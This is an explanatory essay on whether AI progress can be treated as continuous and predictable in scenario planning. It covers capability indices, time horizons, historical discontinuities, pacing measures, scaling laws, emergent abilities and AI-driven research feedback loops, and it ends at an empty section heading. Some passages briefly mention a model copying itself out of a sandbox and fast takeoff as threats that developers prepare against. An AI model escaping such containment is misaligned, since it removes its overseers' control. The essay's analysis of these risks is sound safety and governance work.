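# Whether AI Progress Can Be Treated as Continuous and Predictable in Scenario Planning

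## What continuous and predictable mean in AI forecasting

AI forecasting is the attempt to estimate when AI systems will reach particular levels of ability. Governments, companies and researchers use these estimates in scenario planning, in which they write several accounts of how the coming years could go and test their decisions against each one. Most AI scenarios extend a measured trend in capabilities, but people who study the field disagree about when that is justified. Some think the trends are smooth enough to plan on. Others expect progress to speed up or stall on its own, for instance once AI systems do most of the research that improves them. Still others think the trend depends on human decisions, so a regulator who freezes development or a company that pauses training could break it.

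A forecast attaches a date or a probability to an event, and later events count for or against it. A scenario describes one course of events in enough detail to plan around, and its writers need not think it is the most likely one. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, countries coordinate internationally before serious regulation at home. But in *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who are members of the same group, write that in reality it may be good to start with domestic rules. A conditional forecast, which falls between a forecast and a scenario, holds only if a stated assumption holds, such as no deliberate slowdown. Anyone who repeats its date without the condition is making a stronger claim.

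### How forecasters measure capability

Forecasts usually concern the frontier, meaning the highest capability level that any developer has reached at a given time. One way to measure it is with a capability index, a single score that combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). The research group Epoch AI publishes one called the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. It is based on item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))). A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch AI estimates C, D and α together using only benchmark scores, not release dates or computing power, so the method does not force the index to follow a straight line over time.

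Single benchmarks mislead because the same progress looks steady on a test with a shallow slope and sudden on one with a steep slope. Epoch AI compares two tests of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. As a model's index rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI.

The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and in theory a ten-point difference should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The index has the same weaknesses as its benchmarks, since developers can tune models to do well on them. Old scores can also shift slightly when new results are added to the fit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, also uses the method to look for sudden accelerations of the kind that automated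 AI research might cause.

The other common measure is the time horizon, from METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model is expected to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the AI agent on each task six times, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the AI runs. A model's chances on individual tasks near its horizon can be far from 50 percent. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed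 on another third.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by orders of magnitude. Since May 2026 it has also warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR (2026) also notes that different conventions for timing people could change the result by a factor of more than 1.25. Such an error would mostly shift the whole series up or down, so it would weaken claims about today's level more than claims about growth.

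The same progress also has a different shape on each measure. When Epoch AI launched its index, it observed that a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. If that relation holds, an index that rises linearly by 14 points a year implies a time horizon that grows about sevenfold every year.

### Continuous, predictable and slow

Progress is continuous when it has no sudden jumps, so that any very capable system is preceded by a slightly less capable one. It is predictable when someone with only the earlier data could have roughly forecast the later data. It is slow when little changes in a year. A trend can have any one of these properties without the others, and much of the argument about AI comes from confusing them.

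An S-shaped curve is smooth but hard to predict. Its early part looks like exponential growth, and data from before the bend give very little indication of where the ceiling is. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting such a curve to its own results, since small differences in the data would produce very different ceilings.

A staircase, by contrast, is predictable but not continuous, since anyone who has seen a few equal steps at equal intervals can extend the pattern. AI hardware improves in less regular steps. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth in chip performance per dollar at 49 percent a year since 2023, but performance per dollar was nearly flat through mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell generation grew to a majority of new spending. A planner who knew the chip makers' release schedule would have been less surprised than one who knew only the average.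 Strictly speaking, the AI frontier also rises in steps, because it moves only when a developer finishes a better model, so planning depends on how large and how regular those steps are.

Speed is a separate matter from continuity. "Takeoff" is the usual word for the transition from AI with little influence on the world to AI with overwhelming influence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration. As summarised by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, his slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different test, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Even a slow takeoff by this definition would be far quicker than any growth the world economy has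 known. Christiano describes progress as continuous but fast, with AI as another, faster step in hyperbolic growth already under way rather than a switch to a new mode of growth.

Each doubling takes the same time in exponential growth, but less time than the one before in hyperbolic growth. If the first doubling takes four years, the next two, the next one and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into eight years, though the curve never jumps. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's statement of its safety strategy, shows how AI research could behave this way. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. In a standard growth model, A then grows at a rate proportional to A^γ, which gives exponential growth if γ equals 1 and hyperbolic growth if γ is greater than 1. The DeepMind paper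 calls the model highly simplistic, in part because it leaves out the computing power that experiments need. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* uses the comparison of Mount Everest, whose face is gradual and continuous but still dangerous to ski down.

### The choice of horizontal axis

Whether AI progress is smooth depends on what it is measured against. Google DeepMind assumes what it calls approximate continuity, meaning that general AI capabilities will scale fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data. It explicitly does not assume that capabilities will improve smoothly over calendar time. If AI systems become expert at AI research, research effort could jump from one year to the next, and capabilities could jump with it while staying on the same trend relative to effort.

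*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), for example, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If AI assistants quadruple a laboratory's research labour while its compute stays the same, progress per year rises by a factor of about 2.1. A chart of progress against calendar time then bends sharply upward, even though the rule that connects inputs to progress has not changed.

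If research and training stop, a chart of AI capabilities against inputs shows no gap, so approximate continuity could hold through a ten-year moratorium. This kind of continuity is therefore useful to a safety team that wants to know what the next, larger model will be able to do, but a ministry planning for 2029 must also forecast the inputs, which depend on budgets, chip supply and law.

### Discontinuities in years of past progress

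AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure substantially above the extrapolated trend, and measures its size as the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same gain. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* refines this calculation by converting the progress since the last data point into years at the old rate, then subtracting the years that actually passed.

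Suppose a capability index stands at 150 and rises 14 points a year. Six months later, the trend predicts 157, but a new model scores 178. The index has risen 28 points, or two years' worth of progress, in half a year, so the discontinuity is 1.5 years. If the frontier is instead still at 150, the same calculation puts progress half a year behind trend. AI Impacts looked for jumps ahead of trend, but the calculation also works for shortfalls.

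AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) uses much longer time spans than AI planners do. It classes a discontinuity as moderate if it equals at least ten years of progress and as large if it equals at least a hundred. The model in the example would have to score 297 to count as even a moderate discontinuity, on a scale where 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5. AI could therefore progress for a long time without a discontinuity by this standard and still invalidate a five-year plan.

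The answer also depends on which trend the analyst extends. Epoch AI finds that models without step-by-step "reasoning" training advanced at 6 points a year, and at that rate the jump to 178 equals 4.2 years of progress instead of 1.5. The difference is larger for the steamship *Great Eastern*, which was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but 11 or 13 years ahead if the growth was hyperbolic. AI Impacts leaves the choice of trend to the researcher's judgement and uses the word "robust" only for clear departures from a well-formed trend.

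AI Impacts does not count late progress as a discontinuity, even if it arrives all at once. If nothing happens for a hundred years and then a century's expected gains appear together, progress has only returned to the trend. This matters for pauses because compute or ideas may accumulate while a restriction is in force, and developers may be able to gain capability quickly once it ends. This is usually called an overhang. If the frontier stalls for a year and then makes up the lost ground in a month, it is back on trend by this measure, although the people living through that month might not find it smooth.

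### Breaks in level and breaks in slope

The measure captures breaks in level, where a curve jumps or stalls and then continues at its old rate. A break in slope is a change in the rate. For example, book production in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years soon after it. Some events change both the level and the rate. In 1987, one material raised the highest known temperature for superconductivity by the equivalent of 140 years of progress at the earlier rate, and the rate of progress rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year.

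A change in slope is more dangerous for a planner than a temporary stall because the delay it causes keeps growing. Suppose again that the index is at 150 and rising 14 points a year, so that it would reach 178 in two years and 206 in four. If it stalls for six months and then resumes at the same rate, it reaches both levels half a year late. If the rate instead falls to 7 points a year, it reaches 178 two years late and 206 four years late. A change in slope also takes time to recognize. AI Impacts generally waits for two surprising data points in a row before it starts a new trend.

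Breaks also differ in origin. Some are technical, such as a new training method or a shortage of data, and the history of other technologies gives some indication of how often these happen. Others result from people's decisions, such as a law or a company's choice to stop, which may be announced in advance, exempt some developers, or be reversed. The relevant evidence for these is political and commercial.

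### Pauses, freezes, waiting periods and caps

By 2026 the usual word for deliberately slowing AI progress was "pacing". *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) defines it as intervening to delay when developers reach a given capability level. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes pacing, which means choosing the speed of progress, from a pause, which halts progress and later resumes it. This is close to the difference between a break in slope and a break in level. Specific pacing measures act on different inputs.

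| Measure | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Training pause | Some or all training of new frontier models, and so the compute that goes into them | Research, experiments, use of existing models |
| Deployment freeze | Release or use of models | Training |
| Waiting period | For a set time after training, the use of a new model as research labour on its successors | Training, and research with older models |
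| Research compute cap | Computing power for AI research above a set limit | Research below the limit, service to customers |

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, provides an example of a training pause. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, however, Amodei (2026) calls "stopping or pausing AI development" across the industry infeasible and undesirable, and argues for slowing down instead. A treaty can also impose a pause. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training and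 ban dangerous research but keep today's safe applications available.

Amodei also proposes a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, notes that this is a different kind of restriction from the pretraining delay, during which Anthropic's research continues. The waiting period restricts AI research labour but not chips, while a cap on research compute restricts chips but not AI research labour. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest a cap of 15 percent. They illustrate the approach with a company that cuts the share of its compute used for capabilities research from 64 to 19 percent and raises the share used to serve customers from 19 to 51 percent.

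"Freeze" has the least settled meaning of these terms. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) uses it for a capability level above which developers may not use models for AI research. The paper's "deployment lag" is close to what Amodei calls a waiting period. The paper also separates rules that bind only a company's internal use from rules that cover its customers too. Under an internal-only freeze, the public could keep using a model that the company's own researchers were not allowed to use.

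## The case for planning on smooth trends

People who plan on smooth trends expect some surprises in AI progress, but only ones small or rare enough that they can correct a plan as they go. Google DeepMind defends this view at length because its safety strategy depends on it.

### Approximate continuity in a safety plan

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, DeepMind assumes approximate continuity in AI's general ability, which leaves room for jumps in particular skills. A jump is tolerable as long as a model does not go from complete inability to reliable success in one step, since the harms that most worry DeepMind require a model to carry out complex plans reliably. Jumps must also be rare enough to handle with reasonable resources, and each must stay within a narrow skill. A model that suddenly excels at one thing will usually still lack other abilities that a real task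 requires.

The assumption does not cover how fast AI progresses in calendar time, and DeepMind thinks there is a significant chance that AI systems with expert-level research skills would cause a large jump by that measure. Only a drastic acceleration relative to computing power, data and research effort would violate the assumption.

If AI progress is approximately continuous, a developer can prepare for the abilities that might plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale, test its safeguards on each new model and repair the ones that fail. For example, it can improve its detection of misuse before models become better at hacking, and strengthen its sandboxes (the isolated environments in which it runs models) before a model can copy itself out of one. Less predictable gains require wider safety margins. If any new model could be arbitrarily more capable than the last, safeguards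 would have to work against every imaginable ability from the start, and DeepMind argues that adequate protection would then be impractical.

A sharp acceleration would leave little time for this cycle of testing and repair. DeepMind proposes having AI systems do more of the safety work. Progress that jumped in calendar time would then look closer to the trend when measured against the labour that went into preparing for it. This works only if a developer assigns enough of its AI labour to safety and can trust the results. A regulator whose staff and procedures did not speed up with the models would still face the jump.

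### Scaling laws

The most direct evidence for continuity comes from scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the results of training models of different sizes. A simple one is L = aC^(−b), where C is the computing power used in training and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by the same percentage, about 11 percent if b is 0.05. DeepMind cites work by Kaplan and colleagues (2020) in which such trends spanned six orders of magnitude.

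Planners want to know what a model can do, but task performance is less closely tied to compute. According to DeepMind's review, Owen (2024) found that forecasts of broad benchmark scores after a tenfold increase in compute had errors of up to 20 percentage points. Gadre and colleagues (2024) predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of that model's compute. Ruan and colleagues (2024) reduced scores on eight benchmarks, from many model families, to three underlying factors. The first factor rose smoothly with compute over five orders of magnitude.

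Other researchers have fitted task performance directly. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) presents a simple law connecting training compute to benchmark accuracy. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) also accounts for how much relevant text the model receives with the task. Its curves fit models that the researchers had left out of the calculation, across three orders of magnitude of compute. That is a good test of the formula, but an easier one than forecasting a model a thousand times larger than any yet trained.

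DeepMind cites an estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, compute grows tenfold in about 20 months and a thousandfold in five years, so a five-year plan extrapolates far beyond the range in which Owen measured errors of up to 20 points. Better algorithms extend the extrapolation further, because the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved roughly every eight months from 2012 to 2023. Together, the two trends increase effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) about elevenfold a year.

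Compute also explains only part of a model's performance. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that post-training, the further training that follows the first and largest stage, can change performance substantially without changing the compute used in that first stage. Models with similar compute therefore vary widely in performance. To handle this, the paper forecasts the best performance attainable with a given amount of compute instead of the average, and that forecast is also more useful to anyone planning around the frontier.

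None of these laws forecasts the supply of compute, but DeepMind argues separately that the inputs could plausibly keep growing at recent rates for five years. It relies on Sevilla and colleagues (2024), who concluded that electric power, chip supply, training data and the minimum time per training step would not prevent a developer from carrying out a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's by 2030. But fourfold annual growth is faster than the peak rates of mobile phone adoption and human genome sequencing, which grew twofold and 3.3-fold a year, so these precedents offer little reassurance that it will last. Investors must also be willing to pay, and DeepMind expects that to depend on whether each generation of models brings valuable gains.

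### Small improvements and weaker predecessors

DeepMind attributes smooth progress to the way thousands of researchers divide a large problem into many smaller ones. If overall progress requires solutions to all of them, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the solutions can substitute for each other, overall progress is a sum of many contributions whose ups and downs partly cancel. Researchers also tend to take the easiest gains first, which makes a single large gain harder to find later.

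How much the variation cancels out depends on how independent the contributions are. Suppose a year's progress is the sum of 100 contributions of equal expected size. If they vary independently, the relative variation of the total is a tenth of a single contribution's. If each pair has a correlation of 0.1, the fraction is about a third, and adding more contributions barely lowers it. DeepMind claims only that progress on separate problems is partly uncorrelated. Contributions that all depend on the same chips or AI assistants would tend to rise and fall together.

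*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises Paul Christiano's argument that anyone who can build something impressive could probably have built a slightly less impressive version a little earlier, and that this version would have mattered too. On this view, AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. AI Impacts responds similarly to the worry that developers could copy a powerful AI system onto many machines at once. A new audio player can spread just as widely, but on each machine it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying can amplify an existing jump, but AI Impacts finds it hard to see how copying could create one.

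Human evolution is the usual counterexample, since humans can do vastly more than chimpanzees after little evolutionary time apart. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for science or technology, so a small change could produce a large gain in those abilities. AI companies are trying to make useful systems, so they would take such a gain early. This reply is convincing for abilities that companies can measure and sell, but less convincing for abilities that nobody is trying to improve. Christiano still puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

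### How often past technologies jumped

AI Impacts looked for cases of sudden progress in the history of other technologies. Its researchers collected suggestions of inventions that might have caused such progress, found historical data on related measures, and calculated how far each new record was ahead of the earlier trend. They covered 38 trends in 21 areas, and 20 of the trends had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress. They counted 88 such jumps but judged only 20 to be clear departures from a well-formed trend. Ten events produced a clear departure equal to more than a century of progress.

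| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| Steamship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
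| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 |
| Superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Temperature | 140 |

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, estimates that such jumps occur at an average rate of about 0.1 percent per trend per year, or roughly a 1 percent chance per decade. They also made up 1.4 percent of new records in the data. If AI systems set ten records a year, that rate implies one such jump about every seven years. This almost certainly overstates the risk, since many of the historical records were years or decades apart. The base rate depends heavily on whether jumps are counted per year or per record, and it is unclear which suits AI.

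The sample also overrepresents discontinuities, because AI Impacts chose cases that looked discontinuous. It therefore treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* offers a rival list of technologies. In a reply, an AI Impacts researcher noted that the group had investigated eight of them and found large, clear jumps in three, a slightly higher share than the 32 percent of trends with such a jump in the AI Impacts study. But the researcher argued that the true base rate was substantially lower, because some of the eight were broad categories containing many technologies, most of which may have progressed smoothly.

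Only two of the trends concerned AI, and neither had a jump of ten years or more. Chess programs' ratings rose steadily from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, a neural network that greatly improved image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

Grace concludes that large discontinuities are "more common than I thought previously", though still not that common. They were concentrated in product features such as the size of ships or the height of buildings, which are rarely the main purpose of the work. These features had 4.6 jumps of at least ten years' progress per trend, against 0.7 for other measures. This fits the claim that progress is smoother where people try hardest to improve something, but Grace lists that as a question still to investigate. Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the growth rate. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and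 in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. If this quick observation holds up, a planner who sees AI jump ahead of trend should not assume that the old rate will return.

### What a steady trend makes possible

In *Straight lines on graphs*, joelbkr, a researcher who works on METR's time horizons, writes that people who follow AI usually start out suspicious of extrapolation and change their minds when trend lines predict events better than their own guesses do. The essay offers the lines as a starting point for thought and does not claim to prove that they will continue. One of its working assumptions is that AI is much better in some domains than in others but improves at a similar rate in all of them, doubling every three to seven months.

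Assuming that time horizons grow at the same rate across different kinds of work gives a planner dates to work with. If the time horizon for some kind of office work is one-sixteenth of the horizon for software, it would reach today's software level after four doublings, or in 12 to 28 months. A manager who looks only at what AI fails to do today has no such date. joelbkr does not believe the rates are exactly equal, and warns that about 20 effective data points on time horizons are too few to distinguish a real break from noise reliably.

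The trend line is also useful to people who expect it to bend, because they have to explain which input will change and by how much. With two colleagues, joelbkr built a model in which slower compute growth could substantially delay capability milestones. The essay adds that AI labour might make up for the lost compute, and that remarkable milestones may arrive before a slowdown matters.

In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) apply the planning argument to universities and journals. They told groups of ordinary coding agents to make progress in several scientific fields and supplied no ideas of their own. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, drafts and proofs that would take the two researchers months to review. They argue that institutions change over years while models improve over months, so a curriculum or review policy designed for today's models will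 take effect only after newer models have replaced them. They recommend deciding in advance what to do if specific capabilities arrive, such as agents reviewing work as reliably as experts.

Advocates of planning on smooth trends accept that the trend could stop, but much of the preparation would still be useful if it did. A limitation found in one model may disappear in the next, but capabilities that a model has already shown will remain available unless a deployment freeze takes it out of use. A university that trains more people to check AI-generated work would benefit even if models never improved again, because there is already a backlog of unreviewed results. However, a university that closed a graduate programme because it expected agents to take over the field could lose badly if progress stalled. The planning argument therefore supports reversible preparations more strongly than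 irreversible ones.

### Whether anyone could have drawn the line in advance

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects an abrupt takeoff, objects that progress often looks continuous only afterwards, once people know what to plot. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year but which nobody can measure well. Someone publishes a minor paper in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and society is transformed in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Although the growth rate is constant, people who don't know what to measure can't use it to predict the transformation.

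AI Impacts' study mostly describes what happened and does not test what forecasters could have predicted, so it cannot settle whether planners can rely on smooth trends. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) uses transatlantic travel to illustrate the difference. Later data show that steamships were improving linearly, which puts the first non-stop flight about 500 years ahead of the trend. Someone in 1919 could have seen the trend as exponential, and their forecast error would have been much smaller. In other cases the necessary data were secret or scattered across countries, so forecasters might have done worse than the study implies.

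Some researchers in the dispute over emergent abilities explain apparent jumps in particular skills by finding another measure on which progress was smooth. DeepMind acknowledges that this may be hindsight bias, since people usually care about the measure that jumped.

Some historical jumps were foreseeable to anyone who tracked the right variables. Planes got faster for years without affecting the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, because they could not fly that far. Grace estimates that if the Wright brothers' 1903 plane had been able to cross, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. By the time planes had the range, in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the fastest liners. Intercontinental missiles are an even clearer case. A missile that coasts across the Atlantic must travel at roughly 7,000 knots, and rocket speeds were rising faster than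 plane speeds, so someone who followed both trends could have predicted a jump.

Nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors are harder to explain this way. By the time physicists understood that nuclear weapons were possible, it was already worth spending a huge amount to build them. The accepted theory seemed to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin until new materials passed that limit. Nobody would have foreseen either advance from a chart of earlier explosives or superconductors.

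AI forecasters can at least choose some of their variables in advance. Before training a model, a developer knows how much compute it will use and can forecast the model's scores, then check the forecast after training. This answers the objection well for forecasts of broad capability scores, but less well for forecasts of effects on society, which may depend on a threshold that nobody has identified. DeepMind also relies on releasing models in stages so that users discover abilities the developer missed, but those abilities already exist by the time users find them.

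### Conditions for relying on the trend

The case is strongest for forecasts of general capability over one or two years by someone who also has a forecast of compute and research effort. Forecasting when AI will acquire a particular skill or change a particular industry also requires evidence about the thresholds involved.

Planning on smooth trends also requires that developers keep building AI in broadly the same way. DeepMind accepts that a new paradigm would force it to rethink its approach. Even within the current paradigm, a new training method could have its own scaling law and start well above the old trend, although DeepMind considers this unlikely. It also warns that someone outside the laboratories could find a way to get much more out of models already in use, which would give many users untested capabilities at once.

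Finally, the steps between models must be small, since very large jumps are rarest when developers increase scale gradually. A training pause could break this condition. If the compute available to a developer kept growing fourfold a year during a two-year pause, its first training run afterwards could be 16 times as large as its last one before the pause. The next model could then be much more capable than the previous one, even if capability rises smoothly with compute.

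## The case that progress will speed up or stall on its own

AI progress could depart from its trend even if no government or company tried to slow it. It could jump when models pass some threshold of size, speed up once AI systems do enough of the research that improves them, or slow down as developers run short of data, money or electricity. People who expect one of these changes usually accept the measured trends but think the way the technology develops will change them.

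### Sudden abilities in larger models

The argument for jumps comes mostly from early large language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Performance stays near random guessing up to a certain model size and then rises well above it. On a set of arithmetic problems, the GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Google's LaMDA models scored close to zero until they reached 68 billion, so the threshold for one family of models did not carry over to the other.

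The failures of smaller models were also a poor guide to what success would require. Even the largest GPT-3 model could not reliably beat guessing on Word in Context, a test of word meanings. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be at fault. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later did better than guessing without a major change of design. A forecaster who had accepted the developers' explanation would have wrongly expected progress on the test to require a new kind of model.

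Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring explained part of the effect, because a test that accepts only a perfect answer gives no credit for getting closer to it. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this suspicion into a general objection. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a chance p of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that all L tokens are right is p^L. Suppose that an answer has ten tokens and that each larger model in a family raises p by ten percentage points:

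| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |

The smallest model would probably score zero on a test of 100 questions. The last increase in size adds 24 points, although it improves the underlying skill no more than the earlier increases did.

Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong tokens, and the jumps in performance turned into smooth curves. When they added more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also found that two all-or-nothing scores accounted for more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests.

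A sum with one wrong digit is useless to an accountant, so a model's usefulness can rise abruptly while its skill improves steadily. But anyone who knew that the model's accuracy on each digit had reached 80 percent and was rising could have predicted the jump.

### Evidence since the measurement dispute

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, think the objection goes too far. Counting wrong tokens can make a bad answer look good. If a model gives 2724 as the sum of 4237 and 5487, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. Some tasks, including French-to-English translation, also showed jumps under scores that give partial credit. In experiments that Berti and colleagues review, Du and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and still found jumps with smooth scores. The jumps came when a model's pretraining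 loss fell below a certain level, largely regardless of its size. However, Sun and Wang (2025) compared results for thousands of published models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. They trained hundreds of small models at each size to do addition, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. At many sizes, some models learned the general method and the rest did not, forming two distinct groups. The share that learned it rose gradually with size. A laboratory that trains one model per size would see a jump whenever its next model happened to be in the successful group. The two groups also appeared under a continuous score, so all-or-nothing marking had not created them.

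The same thing happened when researchers reset part of a language model with half a billion parameters and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and exam questions. With 5 percent exam questions, most copies scored near zero because they could not handle the multiple-choice format. With 10 percent, some copies learned the format and others did not, and above 20 percent, all of them learned it. A model three times as large learned it every time with 10 percent.

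Chance also affects when an ability appears during training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied ten copies each of five small models. Some copies of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence. All copies of the two largest models did, but at different points in training. Larger models learned it earlier on average. Each jump in ability came when the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. When the researchers transplanted those attention patterns into a version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability.

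Such internal changes might give some warning. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports that, in five public models, a pattern known to precede copying had reached about ten times its baseline while copying was still almost absent. By the next saved version, copying had appeared. But the five models shared key training settings, and copying appeared at the same point in all of them, so this test could not show whether the signal predicts differences in timing between runs. The models were also much smaller than frontier models.

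*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of score explains some but not all reported jumps. The remaining evidence supports jumps in particular skills, which a capability index would mostly average out if they came at different times. An all-or-nothing score may stay near zero until shortly before a skill becomes useful, so a planner who worries about one skill, such as hacking, should ask developers for partial-credit scores, pretraining loss and results from repeated training runs.

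Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, applies a similar argument to the whole field. Erdil thinks extrapolation works well for tasks that AI already does with some competence, but badly for tasks it cannot yet do. A 2016 magazine table of what AI could do did not mention programming, mathematics or answering questions. Later, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.7 percent to economic output over ten years, based on the tasks that existing systems could affect. Erdil considers this estimate reasonable if the same systems only get better, but not if AI acquires new abilities. Erdil instead starts from the computing power and data that a human brain uses. This method gives at least a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2030, though it is very uncertain how hard it will be to find the right algorithms. It gives planners a reason to expect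 surprises but little help in predicting when they will happen.

### How AI research could feed back on itself

Unlike a jump in one skill, which changes the level of the trend, AI that does AI research could change its slope. Suppose an AI system takes over the coding that took up most of a research team's week. The team runs more experiments and finds improvements sooner. Some improvements let the next system do research tasks the last one could not, and others let the same chips run more copies of it. The laboratory then starts the next round with more research labour, without having hired anyone or bought any chips.

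*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, describes a loop that runs through data as well as one that runs through better code. In the data loop, a model spends extra computing time on its answers, and the best answers become training material for its successor. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go this way. In a third loop, groups of AI systems divide up work, become more efficient and use the resources they save to expand.

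Research tends to get harder as a field matures, which works against all three loops. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that sustaining Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. But they point out that a company could probably run 20 times as many AI systems as researchers within hours by moving chips from other work, whereas people take years to train.

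Progress speeds up if research capacity grows faster than the amount of work each new advance requires. Let r be the number of times research capacity doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Each doubling of the total requires twice as much work as the last, but the laboratory works 2^r times as fast, so the time it takes changes by a factor of 2^(1−r). If the first doubling takes 12 months and r is 1.5, the next two take about 8.5 and 6 months. If r is 1, every doubling takes 12 months. If r is 0.5, the next two take about 17 and 24 months, so progress slows down even though AI still helps with research.

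### Tadepalli's model of a self-sustaining acceleration

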